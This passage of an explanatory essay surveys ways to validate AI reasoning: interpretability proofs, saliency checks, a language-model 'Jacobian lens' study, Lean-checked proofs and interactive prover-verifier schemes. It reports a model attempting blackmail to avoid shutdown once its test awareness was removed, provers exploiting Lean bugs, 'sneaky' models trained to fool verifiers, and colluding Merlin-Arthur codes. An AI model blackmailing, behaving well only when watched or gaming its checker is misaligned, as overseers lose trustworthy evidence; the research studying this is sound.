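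The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation grows so quickly with input length that the researchers could manage at most four numbers. Because the network divides into parts, a shorter proof can check only certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on these, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the program can check many cases at once. The program uses the worst case for anything the account leaves unexplained.

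| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proof takes little computation to check, but it guarantees much lower accuracy than the networks' actual 99.92%. The gap depends partly on how faithful the account is. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues obtained higher guarantees for networks whose attention fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade mechanistic explanations. A mistaken account can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the program checks the account against the weights.

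Such a proof covers every possible input, unlike the 3,000-case test in the previous section. But it requires an exact definition of the right answer. Finding the largest of four numbers has such a definition, but nobody can write a formula for which X-rays show COVID-19.

The other difficulty is that an explanation can leave part of the network's behavior unexplained. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice the small errors didn't build up, but the researchers knew of no short explanation for why, and they suspect that often there isn't one. If so, the problem will probably be worse in networks with many layers.

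### Whether there is one right account

Some of the best-known evidence against claims to see inside networks concerns saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for a trained network with those for the same design with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so the two sets of maps should look very different if they reflect what each network has learned. They also compared maps for a normal network with maps for one trained on shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network, produced images that looked similar to saliency maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on what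 the network had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images used. It tested networks on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the sanity check. So the method may be better than it first appeared, but passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that the map is correct.

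These results count against saliency maps, not against the view that reasons must come from the computation. Rudin also criticises the maps, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "flute".

A more serious worry is that an account of one network may not apply to the next. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that many networks similar to the one Nanda and colleagues studied used a different method, averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. Small changes in the networks' width or attention strength caused sudden switches between the two methods, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the second method in parallel. A hospital that updates its software may therefore need a new account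 each time, even if the test scores stay the same.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these networks do share one algorithm when it is described more abstractly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) offers some support, since it found the same kind of periodic features and trigonometric rules in a network that does the addition with pictures of numbers. But a description that fits every network leaves out how they differ, and those differences may cause a particular network's errors.

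Several explanations can also fit a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks for every explanation that met the field's usual standards. When they looked for parts of a network that reproduced its behaviour and then interpreted them, they found many parts that did so perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each. When they started with possible algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one fitted, each in several places. Some of these explanations contradicted one another, even though they had passed strict causal tests.

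If this happens in larger networks, there may be no single answer to what a system's operative reason was. One reply is that people can choose between accounts by further standards, such as how simple they are or how strong a guarantee they support, although a simpler account isn't necessarily truer. Another is that people often don't need to choose. If every account of a COVID-19 network includes the side marker, the doctor can reject the flag without knowing which account is correct. The disagreement matters when one account gives a good reason for the decision and another gives a bad one.

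### How far the method reaches in large models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a network with one layer and one task. Large language models have many layers and perform thousands of tasks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that researchers have no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful, and that people rarely use these methods outside research.

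Researchers studying large models often look for particular concepts and test what those concepts do, rather than trying to recover a whole algorithm. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic released *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues examine several of its Claude models. They use a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to the model's internal state would affect the chance of each word appearing, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand samples of text. The lens can be applied to the state at any point, and it lists words the model is inclined to produce, including words it never writes.

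In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in two of the models and 54% in a smaller one. These swaps are much better evidence of an operative reason than a list of words, although they fail in a sizeable minority of cases.

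The lens also revealed a reason that a behavioural test would have missed. In a fictional scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. After Gurnee and colleagues deleted the patterns for words like these, the model said much less often that it was being tested (3% of runs, down from 71%), and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. But it had originally avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test, a reason that wouldn't apply in a real office.

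The lens misses most of what happens inside the models. The patterns it detects never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the models' internal activity. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the model had to break lines at a regular width, it clearly kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss well-practised misbehaviour in the same way.

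The study comes from the company that makes the models. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, though that is far from an independent check of the main results.

The lens is probably least useful for alien reasons. It describes a model's internal state using single words from the model's vocabulary, so it can't name a concept that has no word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it misses even familiar concepts that take several words, and they are working on extensions. The angle method would be hard to find with the lens because its steps are sines and cosines that the network never expresses in words. Researchers would have to work out what such unnamed patterns mean, as some have tried to do with the chess program AlphaZero.

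## The view that an argument can be checked without being understood: formal proof

If a system can write its reason as a proof, people may not need to interpret anything inside the system. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two, regardless of how the program found them. The pair of factors is a certificate, something supplied with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm it. Defenders of formal proof think that even an argument too long or too strange for anyone to follow can have a certificate, as long as its author writes it in a language strict enough for a machine to check.

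### The four-colour theorem and Simon the Martian

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map in which neighbouring regions must differ. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that each arrangement was reducible, meaning that any map needing five colours and containing it would lead to a smaller map that also needed five. A smallest map needing five colours therefore cannot exist. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, doing far too much work for a person to repeat by hand.

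The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He did not doubt the theorem, but he required a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from start to finish and see that it holds. One lemma in this proof rested on something like a laboratory report that a certain machine running a certain program had produced a certain output. He concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by "proof".

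Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who at first proves his theorems in the ordinary way. Later he starts to justify some lemmas by saying that he has verified them but the proof is too long to include. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of these results, but Simon's prestige is so great that they accept them all, under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought this was no longer mathematics. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form as an appeal to Simon, except that people have evidence that computers are reliable. That evidence comes from engineering and from experience with programs, so he considered the support for the four-color theorem partly empirical.

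Tyler Burge disagreed with this last step in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Knowledge is a priori if its justification does not depend on sense experience, even if a person needs the senses to acquire it. A student has to see the page to read a proof, but the look of the page is not part of the theorem's justification. Burge thought this could also hold when people learn a result from someone else. In his view, intelligible messages normally come from rational sources, so we are entitled to accept what we understand when a source presents it as true, unless we have a reason for doubt. He applied this entitlement to computers as well, as tools that extend human reason. On this account, a person can have a priori knowledge of a theorem from a computer without surveying the proof.

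Both philosophers accepted that people can rationally believe a theorem they have not surveyed, which matters more for validation than whether the knowledge counts as a priori. But Burge's entitlement is hard to apply to language models, because they often produce fluent proofs that are wrong. Anyone who knows this has a reason for doubt, and a model that stated a theorem without a proof would be in Simon's position. A proof checker removes the need to trust the model. A checked proof also concerns the particular result, whereas a test record is evidence about how often a system is right.

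### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a small program can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct (Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

Lean treats each mathematical statement as a type, roughly a label for a kind of object, and treats a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Suppose *h* is a proof that some number *n* is divisible by 4. Suppose also that *f* is a rule, already proved, that turns any proof that a number is divisible by 4 into a proof that it is even. Then *f* applied to *h* is a proof that *n* is even. If *h* were a proof that *n* is divisible by 3, it would have the wrong type for *f*, and Lean would reject the expression. To check a long proof, Lean confirms that the pieces fit together in this way, down to the definitions and a few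 axioms. The check does not depend on what the proof is for or why anyone would try it.

People rarely write these expressions in full. A large program called the elaborator expands their shorthand and runs search procedures to fill in routine steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the finished expression. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. If the kernel is correct, it rejects a bad proof even if the elaborator has bugs or a language model wrote the proof by working in a way no person would.

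Mathematicians wanted machine-checked proofs before language models could prove anything of interest. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and declared themselves 99% sure it was correct. Hales then worked from 2003 to 2014 on a project to have a machine check it.

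The Fields medalist Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own theorems and in 2020 challenged Lean's users to check it. They succeeded, with only minor corrections. According to Lean (2026), a presentation by the Lean project, the team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it. This is a good precedent for the view, although Scholze understood what he was trying to prove and why the method ought to work.

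### When the checker is wrong

Trust in a Lean proof still depends on software, and that software has had faults. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows Lean marking a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The theorem is true, but Lean's approval of this proof was no evidence for it. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next one.

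Faults like this matter more when a machine writes the proofs, because training that rewards whatever Lean accepts also rewards tricks. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) opened a discussion among Lean users about this risk. One user, Niels Voss, recalled that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had depended on a bug. When a search command failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with "sorry", its placeholder for a missing proof, and gave no warning. A command that lists a proof's assumptions would have exposed the gap.

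*Lean4Lean* (2024) considers three ways to make a checker more trustworthy. Developers can test it, but serious errors tend to occur where nobody thought to look. They can also write a second checker independently, or prove mathematically that the checker is correct. The paper takes the second approach with a checker written in Lean itself, and concedes that one written in another language would be more independent. Mario Carneiro found a fault in Lean's kernel while developing this checker.

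The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written Lean kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is more reassuring about programming errors than about a flaw in Lean's underlying logic, which every kernel would reproduce. A proof that the checker is sound can address the concern about the logic.

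### The Riemann Hypothesis

The biggest test of the view so far came in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann Hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. The hypothesis is that all of them, apart from some well-understood cases, have a real part of one half. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof.

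On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found one while working with the company's model Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. Reading the Lean at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

The newsletter thezvi reprints much of the note. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a promising setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He gives one example of Claude's contribution. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. One proof, due to Stepanov, uses functions that are zero many times over at the same point. Derivatives reveal this multiplicity, but whole numbers cannot be differentiated. Ideas from a simpler problem led Alpöge and Claude to consider imitating multiplicity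 with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

The next day Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria from a blog post that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on 12 November, eight days before the release. Xataka summarises the post as four questions to ask of any proof "verified in Lean".

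| Buzzard's question | How people tested it |
| --- | --- |
| Is the formal statement the right one? | The proof used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file. |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code. |
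| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. |

Only the question about the statement requires anyone to understand the mathematics. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Mathlib's version fits on one line. It states that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is one half. It excludes 1 because Lean gives the function a value at that point, while ordinary mathematics does not. An expert has to think about details like this, but only in that line and the definitions it uses, rather than in 17 million lines.

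Some evidence also suggested that the definition was correct. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news item, reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a test might expose a subtle error in the definition.

The comparison with a separate file matters because a Lean project can redefine familiar symbols, so a theorem can look right but mean something else. Comparator, the tool that made one of the comparisons, was new. Rute had written in December 2025 that he did not know whether anyone used it, and had asked people to test it thoroughly before an important proof arrived.

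For the last criterion, the volunteers ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, because Lean source files can run code while they compile. In 2023 Jannis Limperg had used this to produce a "proof" of a false statement, and the problem did not show up in the usual list of assumptions. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. This removes most of the worry about a flaw in the logic that all the kernels share. According to Xataka, another checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero".

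*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That leaves out a possible error in the statement being proved, which every checker would pass. But many people had examined that statement before anyone had proved it, and they had no reason to make it easy for Claude to prove.

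Tymoczko could still describe all this as a series of experiments on machines, but they are much better experiments than the one he had in mind, because anyone can repeat them with their own checker. Unlike in Simon's case, nobody had to take Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic at their word, which was useful because Anthropic had gone public that same week.

### What nobody yet understands

The checks established that the hypothesis follows from the axioms but did little to explain why. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge himself had not mastered all of its mathematics. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann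 Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford calls it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof its author did not fully understand.

The code does not help much. Alpöge admitted in a post quoted by Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He also explained that the proof length of 250,000 pages, which many outlets had repeated, was a joke. A kernel confirms that each step is valid, but it does not identify which steps are essential to the argument and which the author could delete. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that a team it does not name had already cut the code to about 76,000 lines.

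Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring new ideas they could use elsewhere. Early reviewers think a central idea is to adapt methods from the Weil conjectures, a family of results about equations in finite number systems, to the ordinary integers. The proof is currently so long and disorganised that it is hard to judge whether it contains much else of general use.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released more than 900 pages of his own attempted proof, which he had written without AI over almost twelve years. Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, found the approach credible, but Masullo considered the draft unfit to submit. At the end of November, machines had checked the proof Alpöge announced, but nobody could follow it. The hypothesis counts as proved because of that argument. Someone who wanted to know why it is true might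 reasonably have started with Masullo's draft, which specialists could follow, although nobody had finished checking it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The proof could probably win general acceptance based on the checkers' results alone. It is less clear what reviewers would do for two years if they are meant to look for errors that the checkers have already ruled out.

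### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

Alpöge said he had not wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to such a problem. Two months earlier, by contrast, OpenAI had released a written paper together with a Lean proof when it announced a solution to another Millennium problem. That problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's paper argues that the flow can break down. According to Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its proof in Lean.

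According to the copy of the project's description on CodeKK, the theorems correspond to two of the four alternatives in the Clay Institute's official problem. De Moura told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, for its article *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that the proof had passed checkers built and run by members of the Lean community. He attributed the remaining distrust to mathematicians' unfamiliarity with Lean and to ethical complaints about AI companies.

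There is another reason for caution, which concerns the paper and not the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two and found that in places they argue differently. They begin with an example small enough to work through by hand. The theorem is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true. They wrote a bad proof of it, which factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, as the value at *x* = 0 shows, because *p*(0) is 1 and the factorised version gives −1. The other claim is wrong too, since *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1.

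They then asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation:

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = *x*²(*x* − 1) − (*x* − 1) = (*x*² − 1)(*x* − 1) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* is at least −1, so the theorem follows. Lean correctly accepted the proof. But a user who saw only that the "translation" had passed could easily conclude that the written proof was sound.

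The procedure makes this likely. The model has a formal statement and a written proof, and it revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, but no step checks whether the code still follows the written proof. If that proof contains an error, a faithful translation will fail, so the model can succeed only by departing from the proof.

In OpenAI's case, one discrepancy concerns a step that undoes a derivative. Given a function *F*, the step finds another function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is *F*. The paper claims that controlling the first *m* derivatives of this new function requires only the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5.

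The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves of different frequencies. With *m* + 4 derivatives, a wave of frequency *r* contributes at most about 1/*r*³. In two dimensions the number of waves near frequency *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so together they contribute at most about 1/*r*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. The Lean proof requires one more derivative, which lowers the bound for each wave to about 1/*r*⁴, though the sum would be finite without it. The functions here have derivatives of every order, so the extra requirement probably makes no difference to the main theorem. But a mathematician who wanted to use the paper's sharper estimate elsewhere could not cite the Lean code as support for it.

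The other discrepancy is larger. At one point both proofs need to limit the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The paper uses a published theorem to do this, while the Lean proof uses a different argument and arrives at a different bound. The Lean proof would therefore have compiled even if the paper had misapplied the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other, because the code supports only the theorem. They do not claim that the paper contains a mistake. They also present screenshots in which ChatGPT agrees with their concerns, but they had told it what they suspected, so its agreement adds little. The code, which they quote at length, is better evidence.

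OpenAI does not appear to have replied. In its defence, the description of the code that Bastounis and colleagues quote refers to formalisations of the "results" in the papers, which does not commit OpenAI to following the proofs. Read narrowly, "results" means only the headline theorems. But the estimate that needs *m* + 4 derivatives is part of a numbered lemma in the paper, and many readers would expect the "results" to include it.

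A model could instead translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check that translation. They also argue that no general procedure can faithfully translate all mathematical writing, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This is a result about the worst case. People can show that many particular programs stop, and a careful reader can compare a particular paper with its code, as the three of them did.

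Timothy Chow had anticipated this difficulty in the discussion that Rute started. He thought people could agree on a formal statement of a famous conjecture, but that an average referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matched some minor lemma in a preprint. The Riemann proof needed only the easier check because it had one famous statement to match and no written argument, but each lemma in OpenAI's paper needs the harder one.

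In the terms used for the chest X-rays, the Lean proof is a justifying reason for the theorem, and the paper may be an unfaithful explanation of that proof. This hardly matters to a reader who cares only whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the argument, because no machine has checked the part written for people.

### Where there is no statement to prove

Formal proof can also be used outside pure mathematics. Cook suggests verifying that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a contract written as software caps someone's liability. A system could find a solution by entirely alien means and still prove that the solution meets the requirement, provided that people have stated the requirement correctly.

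Stating a claim formally can be difficult even in mathematics. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, marks its versions of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete, so a proof of either version would not yet count as a solution. The difficulty is greater for the doctor with the flagged X-ray, because Lean could confirm that a network's arithmetic gives a score of 0.9 for a particular image, but not that the patient has COVID-19. For claims that nobody can state formally, some researchers have proposed having a second AI system question the first.

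## Checking by questioning: interactive proofs and debate between models

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak party can check the claims of a much stronger party it has no reason to trust. In an interactive proof, the stronger party (the prover) makes a claim, and the weaker one (the verifier) asks questions whose answers it can check. The verifier does not need to know how the prover reached the claim. Researchers have since applied the idea to learned systems, with either a program or a person as the verifier.

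### Two balls and a colour-blind checker

A man with red-green colour blindness has two balls that look identical to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green. To test this, he shows her one ball, hides both behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to bring out the same ball or the other one. He then asks her whether he swapped them.

If she can see a difference, she will always be right. If the balls look identical to her too, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 right answers, the man has very good reason to accept a claim that rests on a perception he lacks, even though he still can't tell which ball is red.

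The man has to keep the coin toss hidden, because if his friend could see his hands in a mirror, she would pass without seeing any colour. The game also shows only that she can tell the balls apart, which she could do from a scratch on one of them. Similarly, a COVID-19 network that relied on side markers would pass the game with X-rays from a sick patient and a healthy one if the images came from the two original collections. The man would have to rule out scratches separately, much as DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them.

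Every interactive proof needs two properties:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier.

Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, so it doesn't matter how strange the prover's methods are. A verifier can check more with two provers that cannot communicate, because it can compare their answers, as police do with suspects they question separately. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a two-prover result in which a verifier with modest computing time can check an exponentially long computation. But that result concerns computations, where every step has an exact definition.

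### Models that prove their own answers

Testing measures a system's average accuracy. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee for the particular answer a user receives. They trained a model to give an answer and then prove it correct to a verifier, a simple program that a person has written and shown to be sound.

Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 6 for 30 and 42. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 3 and −2, which satisfy 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42. Any number that divides both must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

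Amit and colleagues trained small transformers on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs, with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

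The model trained only on answers was nearly always right, but its users could not tell when it was wrong. A model also trained on proofs could often give a correct answer but fail to prove it. Users who checked each proof would therefore never accept a wrong answer, though they would reject some correct ones.

The paper appeared again at a 2025 conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. Amit and colleagues report that their third training method has since become widely used under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". But in much of that training, a program compares the model's answer with one already known to be right. Someone who later asks a new question has no known answer to compare with, so the training may make the model more accurate without giving the user anything to check.

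The method also works only where a person can write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers, which could extend the method to tasks for which nobody can write a checking program, but a learned verifier might rely on a shortcut of its own. According to the paper, the proofs of Gross and colleagues, which use a model's weights, give stronger guarantees but do not yet scale to the problems the paper considers.

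### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapts interactive proofs to classification. A network called Arthur classifies an input from a small part of it. A second program, Merlin, selects a part that should lead Arthur to the right class, and a third, Morgana, selects a part that should lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur receives only the selected part, not the name of the program that selected it, and can answer "don't know".

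Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose they have to sort pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea in every boat picture and the sky in every island picture. Arthur would always be right, although neither feature distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana breaks this code by selecting the sky in a boat picture, which leads Arthur to answer "island". Training then pushes Arthur towards answering "don't know" for sea and sky, and Merlin towards selecting features that do distinguish the two.

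Completeness here is how often Arthur is right with Merlin's selections, and soundness is how often Arthur avoids the wrong class with Morgana's. Wäldchen and colleagues use both to calculate a minimum for the precision of Merlin's features, which is the chance that another picture with the same feature belongs to the same class. If Arthur fails with Merlin at a rate *c*, Morgana succeeds at a rate *s*, and the two classes are equally common, then

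precision ≥ 1 − *c* − *ks* / (1 − *c* + *ks*).

The factor *k* is larger when Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding features, or when features cluster much more in one class than in the other. If *c* and *s* are both 5% and *k* is 1, the precision is at least 90%. If *k* is 10, the guarantee drops to about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

An invented set of pictures shows how clustering causes trouble. One class has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of six fish. The other has six pictures that each show one of those fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Each fruit or fish appears once in each class, so it is evidence for neither. Yet Merlin and Arthur can use "fruit" to mean one class and "fish" to mean the other, and fail on only one picture in seven. Nobody can yet confirm that a real dataset is free of this problem. In tests on handwritten digits,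 the calculated minimum never exceeded the measured precision, but it was far below it when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

In another experiment, the researchers used census data to train Arthur to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. They removed marital status and relationship from the data because Merlin could have used either as a substitute for sex. When the training ignored soundness, Merlin signalled sex through a code, selecting "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When the training required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

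Arthur decides from the selected feature alone, so that feature is, by design, the reason for Arthur's decision. But Merlin selects it after processing the whole input, and the selection may depend on something Merlin does not show. The guarantee also covers only how well a feature predicts the label in the data. In the COVID-19 collections the side marker predicted the label, so Merlin could have shown it every time and met both standards. A radiologist would notice a side marker, but might not know how to interpret a patch of diaphragm.

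### Training for solutions that people can follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

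They then trained the model against a smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They began each new round by training the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

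Over several rounds, the sneaky model needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People also judged the helpful model's solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and far more of them were correct. But it was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, according to a pilot study that the researchers admit had design flaws.

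Whether training worked depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the larger model. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier of equal size did not become harder to fool. This could be a problem when people are the verifiers, because they can't choose how far behind a model they are.

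Kirchner and colleagues aimed to make a model's solutions checkable, whether or not those solutions describe how the model found its answers. A clear solution could therefore justify an answer that the model reached in some other way. The training also moves the model away from solutions that the verifier can't follow so, like Rudin's readable models, it partly avoids alien reasoning instead of validating it.

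### When the checker makes mistakes

Theories of interactive proof usually assume that the verifier makes no mistakes. If the colour-blind man misremembers whether he made a swap in one round out of ten, his honest friend has only a 12% chance of passing all 20 rounds, while someone who guesses is no more likely to pass than before.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes mistakes by the person doing the checking in its theory. Suppose a false claim passes a check with probability at most *q* if the person does the check properly, and the person does so with probability at least *c*. Then a false claim passes each round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

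In their example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against the records. If one requirement out of 100 fails, a proper check misses it 99% of the time. If the organiser does only 90% of checks properly, the chance that a check misses it rises to 99.1%. The organiser would then need 332 consecutive passes to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, but has time for only 20 checks.

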